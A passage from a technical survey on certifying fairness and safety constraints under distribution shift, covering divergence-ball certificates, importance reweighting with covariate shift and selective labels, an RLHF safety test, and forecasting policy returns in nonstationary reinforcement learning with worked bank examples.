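Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, bound a model's average loss over a Hellinger ball. They consider only populations in which every sensitive group has the same share of positive labels, reasoning that a good model should do well when the groups are equal. This differs from a safety constraint because the certificate can exclude even the population that supplied the data. It does so for the Adult data, where men are high earners more often than women. If the ball's radius is too small to include any population with equal shares, there is no certificate.

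Their method divides people by sensitive group $s$ and label $y$. In the more restricted version, only the sizes of these subpopulations change. Let $p_{s,y}$ be the old share of a subpopulation and $E_{s,y}$ the model's average loss in it. Equal label shares mean that the new share is a product $k_s r_y$, where $k_s$ is the new share of the sensitive group and $r_y$ that of the label. With $\eta$ for the Hellinger radius, the certificate is the solution to

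$$\max_{k,\,r}\ \sum_{s,y} k_s r_y E_{s,y} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,y}\sqrt{p_{s,y}\,k_s r_y} \ge 1-\eta^2 ,$$

with each set of shares nonnegative and summing to one. Kang and colleagues describe this as a convex problem, but the objective multiplies $k_s$ by $r_y$, so in general it isn't concave in both together. A standard solver could stop at a local maximum and report a bound that is too low. With two groups and two labels there are only two free numbers, and a fine grid can check the answer.

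The general version also allows the mix of people within a subpopulation to change. It divides the possible values of $k$ and $r$into small cells and, in each cell, uses a bound that depends on the mean and variance of the loss. Because the statistics are estimated from a finite sample, Kang and colleagues put confidence intervals around all of them. With two groups and two labels, and a total failure probability of $\delta$, each interval is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/8$ in the restricted version and $\delta/12$ in the general one.

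They tested the certificates on six data sets, using small neural networks and 30,000 randomly generated populations for comparison. The restricted bound was usually close to the worst loss among these populations, and the general bound was further away. For Adult, they also compared their trained model with a hypothetical one that has the same overall error rate of 14.8% in every subpopulation:

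| Hellinger radius | Only sizes change, trained model | Only sizes change, equal-error model | Anything changes, trained model | Anything changes, equal-error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.148 | 0.274 | 0.266 |
| 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.559 | 0.553 |
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.148 | 0.828 | 0.824 |

If only the sizes change, equal errors give complete protection. When anything can change, they make almost no difference.

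The figures are high mainly because the Hellinger ball contains populations on which the model performs very badly. The worst-case error rate over the whole ball can be calculated exactly. Starting from 14.8%, it rises to 26% at a radius of 0.1, 54% at 0.3 and 81% at 0.5. These values are slightly lower than the certificate's, although the calculation ignores the requirement of equal label shares. Kang and colleagues say that their general bound is not guaranteed to be tight, but a better proof could lower the figures only a little for a user who has to cover the whole ball.

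### Wasserstein audits

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) audits fairness over a Wasserstein ball. It trusts the recorded labels and sensitive attributes, so it assigns an infinite transport cost to changing either. Every population in the ball therefore has the same share of each combination of sensitive group and label as the data, and only the features can differ. If A and B are the sensitive groups, the running example's change from 30% to 60% is outside the ball at any radius.

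The bound is simple when nobody's features can move by more than $r$, because the model's decision can change only for people within $r$ of its decision boundary. The shift that most widens the gap between men and women moves every refused man within $r$ of the boundary to the approved side and every approved woman within $r$ to the refused side. Suppose these refused men are 3% of all men and these approved women are 4% of all women. The shift then raises the gap from 0.09 to $0.09 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.16$, just above the tolerance of 0.15.

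If the limit applies to the average movement instead, each person's movement counts toward a shared total. The algorithm calculates everyone's distance to the boundary and moves the people who widen the gap most per unit of distance, until it reaches the limit. Moving one person changes a small group's rate more than a large group's, so small groups make the audit stricter.

Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the model doesn't use the sensitive attribute, that its score changes at a clear rate near the boundary, and that people don't cluster too densely there. They consider a ball around the sample with a radius above $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $\alpha$ is some constant. They prove that if $n is large enough, then with high probability, the worst gap in the ball is at least the true gap in the population that supplied the data, for every model in the class at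 once. The data therefore don't need to be split into candidate and safety sets.

This guarantee is about sampling error. Ehyaei and colleagues recommend a radius of $r + \alpha/\sqrt{n}$ for a future shift of size $r$, where $r$ covers the shift and $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ covers sampling error. The recommendation doesn't follow from the inequalities they state, because the second inequality limits how far the audit can *overstate* the worst gap, and a safety guarantee has to limit how far the audit can understate it. The theorem also proves only that $\alpha$ exists, without giving a value to use in the formula.

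In their main experiment, they drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records each from a data set of home-equity credit applications. For each one, they trained a classifier and ran the audit with a radius of 0.01. The worst-case gap was usually above the gap in the full data set, while the ordinary estimate from the sample was often unreliable. The population did not change in this experiment, so it is evidence that the audit copes with small samples.

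### Robust off-policy evaluation

The same idea applies to a decision rule that the user has never deployed. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits*, study decisions with a single step, such as choosing one treatment for each patient. Let $W = \pi_e(a \mid x)/\pi_b(a \mid x)$ be the importance weight between the new policy and the old one, and let $R$ be the reward. The lowest average reward in a relative-entropy ball of radius $\rho$ is

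$$\sup_{\lambda > 0}\Big\{ -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[W e^{-R/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\rho \Big\} .$$

The weight $W$ corrects for the change of policy, and the exponential and the penalty $\lambda\rho$ allow for a change in the environment. A new policy that succeeds for 84% of patients today could succeed for as few as 58% if the environment shifts within a ball of radius 0.192. The support condition still applies. As in a fairness test, the old data cannot determine $\rho$.

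### Are the bounds vacuous?

Taturyan and colleagues argue that a divergence ball wide enough to cover realistic changes in group shares is uninformative. They calculate the relative-entropy radius needed to cover every group share from 10% to 90%. The radius is 0.37 if the group is half of the training data, 0.79 if it is 30%, and 1.15 if it is 20%. Balls this large also contain populations in which the features and labels within each group have changed drastically.

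In the running example, group B starts at 30% of the population, so the ball's radius is 0.79. That ball allows an error rate as high as 0.73, even though the rate can't exceed 0.28 if only the group shares change.

But the objection is to balls without structure, and most of it disappears once the user restricts what can change. Taturyan and colleagues recognise that group distributionally robust optimization, which takes the worst case over mixtures of known groups, covers the same shifts in group shares as their own method. The label-shift bound of Chen and colleagues and the restricted certificate of Kang and colleagues were both reasonably tight because they also restrict what can change.

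A structured set may not cover the real shift. When Taturyan and colleagues applied their Californian model to other states, its parity gap grew mostly because of differences within racial groups, which a guarantee for every possible racial mix doesn't cover. A wide ball probably covers the real shift, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

A user can combine the two by giving a range for the group shares and a small chi-square ball for the people within each group. With $q_t$ for the new share of group $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ for the mean and standard deviation of $H$ in it, the worst mean is at most

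$$\max_{q}\ \sum_t q_t\,\big(\mu_t + \sqrt{\rho_t}\,\sigma_t\big) .$$

In the running example, suppose group B's share can rise to 40%. The model then stays within its limit of 0.20 for a radius of up to 0.003 in each group, which allows the error rate to rise from 10% to 11.7% in group A and from 30% to 32.5% in group B. An expert would find it easier to judge whether this modest allowance is enough than to judge a single radius for the whole population.

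## Reweighting by features with unlabelled deployment data

Before the bank opens its rural branches, it can only guess how its applicants will change. Once the branches open, it receives applications listing incomes, debts and occupations, although it will not know for a year or two who repays. The bank can compare these features with those of earlier applicants to estimate how much more or less common each type of applicant has become.

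### When features are enough

Features without outcomes are enough under covariate shift, where $\Pr(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. The part of the importance weight that involves outcomes then cancels, which leaves

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} .$$

Shifty depends on within-group invariance instead, and either assumption can hold without the other. Suppose a recession lowers rural incomes, but people with a given income repay as often as before. Covariate shift holds with income as $X$, but within-group invariance fails because the rural group now has a different mix of incomes. If the rural share hasn't changed, Shifty would give everyone a weight of 1 and so wouldn't correct for the change in incomes.

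For the reverse case, suppose half the applicants in both the city and the countryside have low incomes. Low-income applicants repay 60% of the time in the city and 80% in the countryside, where rents are lower. The rural share of applicants rises from 20% to 70%, and nothing changes within either group. Repayment among all low-income applicants rises from 64% to 74%, so covariate shift fails if $X$ contains only income. The income distribution stays the same, so this time the feature-based weights all equal 1.

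The bank can fix the second case by including location in the features it weights by, whether or not the model uses it. Once $X$ contains $T$, within-group invariance implies covariate shift. For a fairness constraint, $X$ must also contain $S$, or at least the distribution of $S$ given $X$ must be stable. Even a long list of features may not be enough. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) cites recent empirical studies in which adjusting for observed variables was often insufficient. The bank can't detect this failure from unlabelled data, because the failure concerns outcomes, which that data doesn't include.

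### The weighted test

The bank can train a classifier to tell new records from old ones. If the classifier gives a record with features $x$ a probability $p(x)$ of being new, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}} .$$

The bank then uses these weights in the safety test as Shifty uses its group weights.

Almeida, Bravo and colleagues at the Instituto Superior Técnico and the fraud-detection company Feedzai built such a test in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (2025). It extends Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues that tests many settings of one trained model. In fraud detection, the setting is a threshold $\lambda$, and the model flags every transaction that scores above it. The user tests the thresholds in a fixed order, safest first, stops at the first one that fails, and picks the passing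 threshold that misses the least fraud.

This needs no correction for the number of tests. A violating threshold can get onto the list only if the first violating threshold in the order passes its own test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The order must not depend on the data used for testing.

Each test works like a series of bets. For losses $H_i$ between 0 and 1, a limit $\tau$ and a largest possible weight $w_{\max}$, the user starts with a capital of 1 and updates it record by record:

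$$K_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \nu_i\,\frac{w(X_i)H_i - \tau}{w_{\max}}\right) .$$

The stake $\nu_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier records. A threshold passes if the capital reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for $\delta = 0.05$. If the true risk is above $\tau$, every bet loses on average, so the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. This guarantee holds at any sample size without assuming normality, provided the weights and $w_{\max}$ are correct.

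For a rate that conditions on an event $\xi$, such as a false-positive rate, Almeida and colleagues use an equivalence:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H \mid \xi] \le \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,(H\,\mathbf{1}_{\xi} + \tau\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not }\xi})\big] \le \tau .$$

The rewritten loss treats people outside the event $\xi$ as if their loss were exactly at the limit. The user no longer has to estimate how common $\xi$ is, and Shifty's weights did not account for the error in that estimate. In the earlier example, group A grew from 5% to 50% and the test released a violating model 17% of the time. A $t$-test on the rewritten loss would release it about 6% of the time, given exact group shares. The remaining excess over 5% comes from the normal approximation.

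### Fraud detection and images

The comparison method was rejection sampling, which Park and colleagues had adapted to this problem in 2022. It keeps each old record with probability $w(x)/w_{\max}$ and discards the rest, so that the remaining records resemble the new population. On average it keeps $n/w_{\max}$ records. With weights of 0.375 and 3.5, the bank would keep 29% of its records, while weighting would give an effective sample size of 39% of the original. Weighting never does worse by this measure, because $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] \le w_{\max}$. Rejection sampling has the advantage that the losses remain 0 or 1, so the user can apply an exact binomial test.

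For the fraud experiment, Almeida and colleagues divided a public data set on bank account fraud into three populations with low, medium and high credit-risk scores. They assigned records without looking at the labels, which guaranteed that the covariate shift assumption held. Each population in turn served as the target, and the other two supplied the labelled data. The false-positive rate had to stay below 5% with 95% confidence, and they checked whether its 95th percentile over 1,000 runs was below 5%.

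Without weights, the 95th percentile of the rate was about twice the limit in the high-risk population, and the test was stricter than necessary in the other two. Weighting consistently missed less fraud than rejection sampling, and both kept the rate within the limit in nearly all cases. The exception was the medium-risk population, where the 95th percentile was about 0.25 percentage points above the limit, so more than 5% of those runs violated the constraint. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to errors in the weights. Their runs reused a single set of weights estimated from all the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the result would vary with the weights.

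The image experiment used DomainNet, which has six kinds of picture, including photographs, sketches and clip art. The model trained on all six kinds and was then deployed on one. For each picture, it returned a set of possible labels, which had to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. This constraint held only for photographs and quick drawings, so the relation between features and labels probably differed between kinds of picture. For the other four kinds, weighting brought the error closer to the limit but not within it. Weighting again gave smaller sets than rejection sampling, but where the covariate shift assumption fails, using the data more efficiently can make violations worse.

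### Large weights and clipping

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows that reweighting one population to match another can require very large weights even when the two are nearly identical. In a version of its example adapted to the bank, suppose delivery riders were 1 in 10,000 old applicants. Of the new applicants, 95% come from the old mix and the other 5% are all riders. A rider's weight is then 501 and everyone else's is 0.95. The bank expects one rider among 10,000 safety records, and there is a 37% chance that the records include none. The effective sample size is about 385.

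Hoeffding's margin grows with the largest weight, but some bounds depend instead on the average squared weight, which is less sensitive to one rare type. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* gives learning guarantees for unbounded weights if this average is finite, and the bounds in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) use the sum of squared weights. Neither the average nor the sum is small for the riders.

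Clipping replaces every weight above a level $C$ with $C$. This understates the risk, but for a loss between 0 and 1 the user can bound by how much:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(w,C)\,H\big] + \Big(1 - \mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(w,C)\big]\Big) .$$

The last term is the share of the new population that clipping removes from the average, and the bound assumes that the model is always wrong on it. The user can estimate it from the clipped weights alone. Take a model that makes errors on 10% of every type of applicant, with a limit of 0.20 and 10,000 safety records:

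| Clipping level | Allowance for clipping | Hoeffding margin | Bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.122 | 0.267 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.612 | 0.753 |
| None | 0 | 6.13 | 6.23 |

The bank can release this model only with the most aggressive clipping, at 2. Clipping at 2 would be a bad choice for the rural expansion, where a fifth of the old applicants have a weight of 3.5, because it would require an allowance of 0.30, more than the whole limit.

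Wang and Goel work with prediction sets, where the allowance becomes a slightly higher coverage target. They clip while estimating the weights instead of afterwards, which makes the estimates more stable and lets them prove a finite-sample guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ for *learned* weights. The guarantee requires the true ratio to belong, at least nearly, to the class of functions the user searches, and the required sample can be very large. For a clipping level of 2, $\delta = 0.05$ and an average weight error of 0.05, one term in their sufficient sample size is about 8 million records, before applying a constant that they don't state. In experiments on synthetic data and wildlife-camera photographs, their method gave more stable coverage than ordinary weighting.

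### Error in the estimated weights

Most finite-sample proofs treat the weights as known. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound what happens when they aren't. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed model,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w H] - \mathbb{E}_Q[H]\big| \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[|\hat w - w|\big] .$$

The error on the right doesn't shrink as the user adds safety records. In the running example, group B grows from 30% to 60% of the population and the error rate rises to 0.22. If the estimated weights correspond to a share of only 50%, the weighted mean is 0.20. With 40,000 safety records and a limit of 0.21, a $t$-test would then pass the violating model in 99% of repetitions, because the confidence interval is narrow and centred near 0.20 instead of 0.22.

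A user who knew the average weight error could add it to the bound, but computing it requires the true weights. In this example it is 0.2, ten times the actual mistake in the error rate. Park and colleagues instead sort records into bins and compute an upper confidence bound on the weight in each bin, so $\delta$ also covers the uncertainty in the weights. Almeida and colleagues decided against this because nobody has a rule for choosing the number of bins or the allowance for variation within them. Aldirawi and colleagues leave a finite-sample guarantee with estimated weights to future work.

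Estimated weights can work well in practice. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) reports that risk stayed under control in simulations with three shifts of increasing complexity. However, the true weights were mild, because each shift came from accepting records with probabilities that were not close to zero for most people. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimating the ratio for images can be prohibitively difficult, and proposes a form of quantile regression to avoid this estimation. For a similar reason, Almeida and colleagues computed their image weights from the model's class scores rather than the pixels.

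### Average risk is a different promise

Some of these methods control only the average risk. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) chooses a setting $\hat\lambda$ so that the expected loss on a new person is at most $\tau$, where the expectation is over both the new person and the calibration data. Suppose an algorithm returns a model with an error rate of 0.10 in 80% of runs and 0.50 in the other 20%. The average is 0.18, which satisfies a limit of 0.20, but a fifth of the runs violate that limit. A safety test with $\delta = 0.05$ allows violations in at most 5% of runs. An algorithm that meets this requirement can still exceed the limit on average, since its average risk could be as high as 0.24 if the error rate is 1 in the runs that fail.

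Aldirawi and colleagues tested average control in an object-detection experiment without any shift. The mean loss was close to its target of 0.33, but the measured loss exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits. Average control is therefore of little use to a bank that calibrates once and then uses the model for a year, because that one calibration may give a loss above the target.

Controlling risk on average has an advantage under covariate shift. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* can choose a separate setting for each new person based on their features, and its guarantee then holds even when the weights are unbounded. The paper also leaves estimated weights to future research.

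### Outcomes known only for people approved in the past

The bank's old records have a gap that importance weights for features don't fill. It knows whether an applicant repaid only if it approved the loan. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem, called selective labels, together with covariate shift. Let $D = 1$ if the bank observed the outcome, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of that for an old applicant with features $x$. They prove that

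$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[w(X)\,\frac{D}{\pi(X)}\,H\right] .$$

The second factor lets each approved applicant also represent similar people whom the bank refused. Suppose low-income people rise from 20% to 40% of applicants. In the past, the bank approved 25% of low-income applicants and 80% of the others. The model is wrong about 30% of low-income applicants and 10% of the others.

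| Correction | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.114 |
| Covariate shift only | 0.134 |
| Selective labels only | 0.140 |
| Both | 0.180 |

The last figure is correct. The combined weight of a low-income applicant with a known outcome is $2/0.25 = 8$, and 1,000 old applications provide about as much information as 270 from the new population.

The formula needs four assumptions. The first two are covariate shift and a bounded density ratio. The third is that every type of applicant had some chance of approval, which fails if the bank refused everyone below a fixed income. The fourth is that, among people with the same recorded features, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. This fails if a loan officer met the applicants and based decisions partly on something relevant to repayment that never went into the file. Neither this assumption nor covariate shift can be tested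 directly with the data.

Ulichney and Coston don't simply average the weighted losses. They train a second model $\hat\mu(x)$ to predict the loss from the features, average its predictions over the new population, and use the old outcomes to correct it:

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_{\text{new}} \hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}\sum_{\text{old}} \hat w(X_i)\,\frac{D_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\,\big(H_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big) .$$

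The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in $\hat\mu$ and in the weights, so it is small when both are moderately accurate. However, the confidence intervals are only asymptotically valid. A safety test built on them would be quasi-Seldonian, because the bound $\delta$ on its failure probability would hold only approximately.

They tested the estimator on intensive-care records from four hospitals in eICU, a US database. They trained a model at one hospital and evaluated it at the other three, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. With real patient features but simulated outcomes, their estimator had the least bias at all three. The bias from correcting only for covariate shift grew as testing decisions depended more on patients' features. They then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For two of the four outcomes,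 the uncorrected error at some hospitals was well below their estimate, but nobody knows the true error for the untested patients. In further simulations, every estimator was biased when a hidden factor influenced both testing and outcomes, or when $\Pr(Y \mid X)$ changed.

### Prompts as features

A language model's safety test covers the prompts in the held-out data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, a cost model trained on human judgements of harm scores the candidate model's responses to those prompts. The method, HC-RLHF, releases the candidate if a $t$-test bound on the mean cost is within the limit. In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta = 0.1$, every candidate passed and none violated the constraint. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. All the prompts came from the same source.

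The paper acknowledges that the guarantee assumes prompts have the same distribution in training and deployment. It warns that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. It leaves safety under such shifts to future work.

The first of these changes is a covariate shift, with the prompt as $X$. Suppose the mean cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and 4 on harmful ones, and the constraint requires an overall mean of at most 0. If 2% of prompts are harmful, the overall mean is −0.9 and the model satisfies the constraint. If more than 20% are harmful, the model violates it, even though it answers each prompt as before.

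Once deployment prompts are available, the developer doesn't need weights for this constraint. The cost model supplies the score, so the developer can run the candidate on a fresh sample of those prompts and repeat the test. Before deployment, or if privacy rules prevent the developer from storing prompts, the developer can reweight old prompts instead, but the density ratio for text is hard to estimate. Reweighting also can't cover a way of phrasing harmful requests that never occurred in the old data.

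Both approaches depend on the cost model's scores being comparable between prompts. HC-RLHF trains the cost model only on pairs of responses to the *same* prompt, with a loss that depends on the difference between their costs. Adding a constant to every cost for one prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so the training objective doesn't determine whether a cost of −1 means the same degree of harm on a medical question as on a request for a weapon. When the mix of prompts shifts, the mean cost may change partly because of these arbitrary constants.

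## Forecasting how a policy will perform in a changing environment

Importance weights correct for a change that the bank can already describe, using either new group shares or a sample of new applications. If conditions change every month, the bank must apply its policy to a future population that nobody has sampled yet. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn sequences of decisions, have addressed this by forecasting a single number, the performance of a given policy at a future date.

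### A different environment in every episode

The basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$, a policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ based on the state $x_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$. Transition probabilities then determine the next state. One run is an episode, such as a day of insulin dosing, and its return is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

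A nonstationary decision process is a sequence $M_1, M_2, \dots$ of decision processes, one for each episode. Transition probabilities and rewards can change between episodes but not during one. The possible states and actions, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states stay the same.

The expected return of $\pi$ in episode $i$ is $J_i(\pi)$. The user has data from episodes 1 to $k$ and wants to know $J_{k+m}(\pi)$, the expected return $m$ episodes ahead. If that return must be at least $\tau$, the constraint function is $g(\pi) = \tau - J_{k+m}(\pi)$.

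If the environment can change arbitrarily, no useful guarantee is possible. Two environments can be identical up to episode $k$, after which the policy does well in one and badly in the other. The data have the same distribution in both, so an algorithm releases the policy equally often in both. To keep its failure rate within $\delta$ in the bad environment, it can release the policy in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs in the good one too. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by treating the problem as high-confidence forecasting of a time series, which "in complete generality is infeasible".

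### Slow change in the environment is not enough

An obvious remedy is to assume that the environment changes slowly. Suppose that between consecutive episodes, the transition probabilities from any state and action change by at most $\epsilon_P$ (summing the absolute changes over all next states), and expected rewards change by at most $\epsilon_R$. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, then Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that

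$$|J_{k+m}(\pi) - J_k(\pi)| \le \frac{m}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This is a Lipschitz bound, meaning that it limits how much performance can change per episode. The limit is often too generous to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, a transition change of 0.001 and fixed rewards, performance may move by

$$\frac{0.99 \cdot 1}{0.01^2}\cdot 0.001 = 9.9$$

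per episode. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so the bound allows performance to cross the whole range in about 20 episodes.

The bound is this large because a change in the transitions affects every step, and a different transition at any step can eliminate all later rewards. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the bound holds with equality, but the example uses a discount factor of 0. This removes the transition term, so the example shows only that the reward term is tight.

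Still, the transition term can be close to the actual change in return. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step in a good state and −1 per step in a bad state that it can never leave. At first it never slips into the bad state. Then the chance of slipping rises by 0.0005 per step with each new episode, which is a transition change of 0.001 because the chance of staying in the good state falls by the same amount. The policy's expected return drops from 100 to 90.6 after one episode and to about 0.5 after 20, when the chance of slipping is 1% per step.

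### Assuming a trend in performance

Chandak and colleagues therefore make an assumption about performance directly. For every policy, they assume that the expected return in the environment that actually occurs in episode $i$ is

$$\phi(i)\,w + \xi_i .$$

Here $\phi(i)$ is a list of $d$ time features that the user chooses, $w$ is an unknown vector of coefficients, and the $\xi_i$ are independent random disturbances with mean zero. With $\phi(i) = (i, 1)$, performance follows a straight line. A Fourier basis of sine and cosine waves can fit many other shapes, and a constant feature alone gives the usual assumption that nothing changes. Each policy can have its own coefficients, and the disturbances need not follow a known distribution.

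Chandak and colleagues call this assumption smooth performance, but the forecast works only if the *same* coefficients describe the past and the next $m$ episodes. Smoothness alone isn't enough, because a curve can be smooth up to today and then bend in any direction. They acknowledge that a fixed set of features implies a global structure, such as a repeating cycle. They suggest goodness-of-fit tests, which can detect a poor fit to the past but can't show that the pattern will continue.

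The assumption seems plausible for a robot whose battery slowly degrades, or for recommendations to a user whose interests drift. It also requires that past actions don't influence the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) removes this restriction.

### Reweight, regress, extrapolate

The forecast treats a policy's past performance as a time series, an idea from Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*. The policy may never have been used, so the user first has to estimate what it *would* have earned in each past episode. If policy $\beta_i$ was in use in episode $i$, the estimate is

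$$\hat J_i(\pi) = \sum_t \left(\prod_{l=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_l \mid x_l)}{\beta_i(a_l \mid x_l)}\right)\gamma^t R_t .$$

This is off-policy evaluation, refined so that each reward is multiplied only by the weights of the actions up to that point, because later actions can't have affected it. The transition probabilities still cancel because they stay fixed within an episode. The user needs only the recorded actions, their probabilities and the rewards, and the support condition must hold.

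The second step is an ordinary least-squares regression of these estimates on the time features. The third extends the fitted curve to episode $k+m$:

$$\hat J_{k+m}(\pi) = \phi(k+m)\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Y ,$$

where $Y$ lists the $k$ estimates and the rows of $\Phi$ are $\phi(1), \dots, \phi(k)$.

As an example, suppose the bank contacts customers who have missed a payment and counts how many catch up. It has been choosing between a phone call and an app message by tossing a coin. It is considering two new policies: phone-first, which would call 80% of these customers and message the rest, and app-first, which would do the reverse. In month 1, 70% of the customers it phoned caught up, against 30% of those it messaged. For phone-first, the weights are $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for a call and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for a message, so the estimate is

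$$0.5 \cdot 1.6 \cdot 70 + 0.5 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 30 = 62\% .$$

Repeating this for five months gives the following estimates, with a straight line extended to month 6:

| Month | Phone-first | App-first | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | −0.4 |
| 2 | 59% | 41% | −0.1 |
| 3 | 61% | 49% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 57% | 48% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 54% | 51% | 0.8 |
| Average | 58.6% | 45.4% | |
| Forecast for month 6 | 53.2% | 55.3% | |

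Phone-first's rate falls by 1.8 percentage points a month, while app-first's rises by 3.3. App-first would have done worse in every past month, but its forecast is higher. If the bank requires a rate of at least 55%, phone-first would pass based on its plain average, even though its forecast is below 55%.

Extrapolation makes the estimate noisier. If the monthly errors are independent and equally large, a forecast one month ahead has 5.5 times the variance of the plain average, and a forecast three months ahead has 13.5 times. App-first's 2-point lead could easily be chance, so a safety test would need a confidence interval around the forecast. The straight line also can't continue for long, because by month 20 it would predict that more than 100% of app-first customers catch up.

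Thomas and colleagues tested forecasting on real marketing data. At one company, the rate of orders per website visit differed significantly between the first 500 days and the next 500. The standard practice of averaging past estimates always lags behind such a trend. They replaced it with ARIMA, a family of time-series models that predict each value from recent values and errors. On the data set with the strongest change, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.0068 to 0.0033. With mild change it fell by about 14%, and with little change the two methods did equally well. They measured these errors against later off-policy estimates because the true performance was unknown, and they acknowledged that they had no theoretical results for the approach.

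### Prognosticator and its negative weights

A user who can forecast the performance of any policy can also search for the policy with the best forecast. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, do this with an algorithm called Prognosticator. It alternates between two stages:

1. Run the current policy for $m$ episodes and store the actions, their probabilities and the rewards.
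2. Adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ by gradient ascent to raise its average forecast over the next $m$ episodes, then return to the first stage.

The forecast is a weighted sum of past estimates, so its gradient is a weighted sum too:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat J_{k+m}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \zeta_i\, \nabla_\theta \hat J_i(\theta), \qquad \zeta_i = \big[\phi(k+m)(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\big]_i .$$

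The weights $\zeta_i$ depend only on the episode numbers and the time features. The last column of the table lists them for the bank's example. The weight for month 1 is −0.4, so if app-first had done 10 points worse in that month, its forecast would be 4 points higher, because a lower start makes the upward trend steeper. Prognosticator therefore searches for policies that would have done badly in some past episodes, provided that they would have improved since.

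Methods that average all past data, or give more weight to recent data, use only positive weights, so they could never rank app-first ahead, because it was behind in every month. With a Fourier basis, the signs of the weights alternate over time, which favors repeated improvements instead of one long rise.

The weights sum to one if the features include a constant, so the forecast is still correct on average if the environment never changes. Chandak and colleagues therefore see little reason not to use the method whenever change is possible. But the forecast is noisier than a simple average, and in two of their three simulations, the method that weighted all past data equally did best when nothing changed.

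Importance weights add more noise. Prognosticator includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, which keeps later importance weights moderate and makes it possible to detect changes in states the policy would otherwise stop visiting. A second version uses weighted least squares to fit the trend to the observed returns, giving more influence to episodes whose actions the new policy would have been likely to take. This introduces some bias but reduces the variance.

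Chandak and colleagues compared Prognosticator with a method that learned only from the newest data and one that used all past data equally. They tested the methods in simulations of a recommender system with seasonal user tastes, an agent chasing a moving goal, and insulin dosing for a patient whose body parameters oscillated. In the first two simulations, the performance of both alternatives fell quickly as the environment changed faster, while Prognosticator's fell less. Insulin dosing has a continuous range of actions, which makes importance weights vary widely. In that simulation, the basic version of Prognosticator did no better than the method that used all past data equally, and only the weighted version did well.

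These results are for the best of 2,000 settings per algorithm in each environment, and Prognosticator was sensitive to the size of its randomness bonus. Chandak and colleagues themselves warn, in their work on safe policy improvement, that best-case results show what an algorithm can achieve, not what it is likely to achieve. Seasonal and oscillating changes also suit a Fourier basis, so the tests provide less evidence about trends of other shapes.

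*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) forecasts the environment with ARIMA and trains the policy using a learned model of it. Prognosticator, which the paper uses as a baseline, avoids modelling the environment by forecasting only the return.

### Borrowing from matching dates

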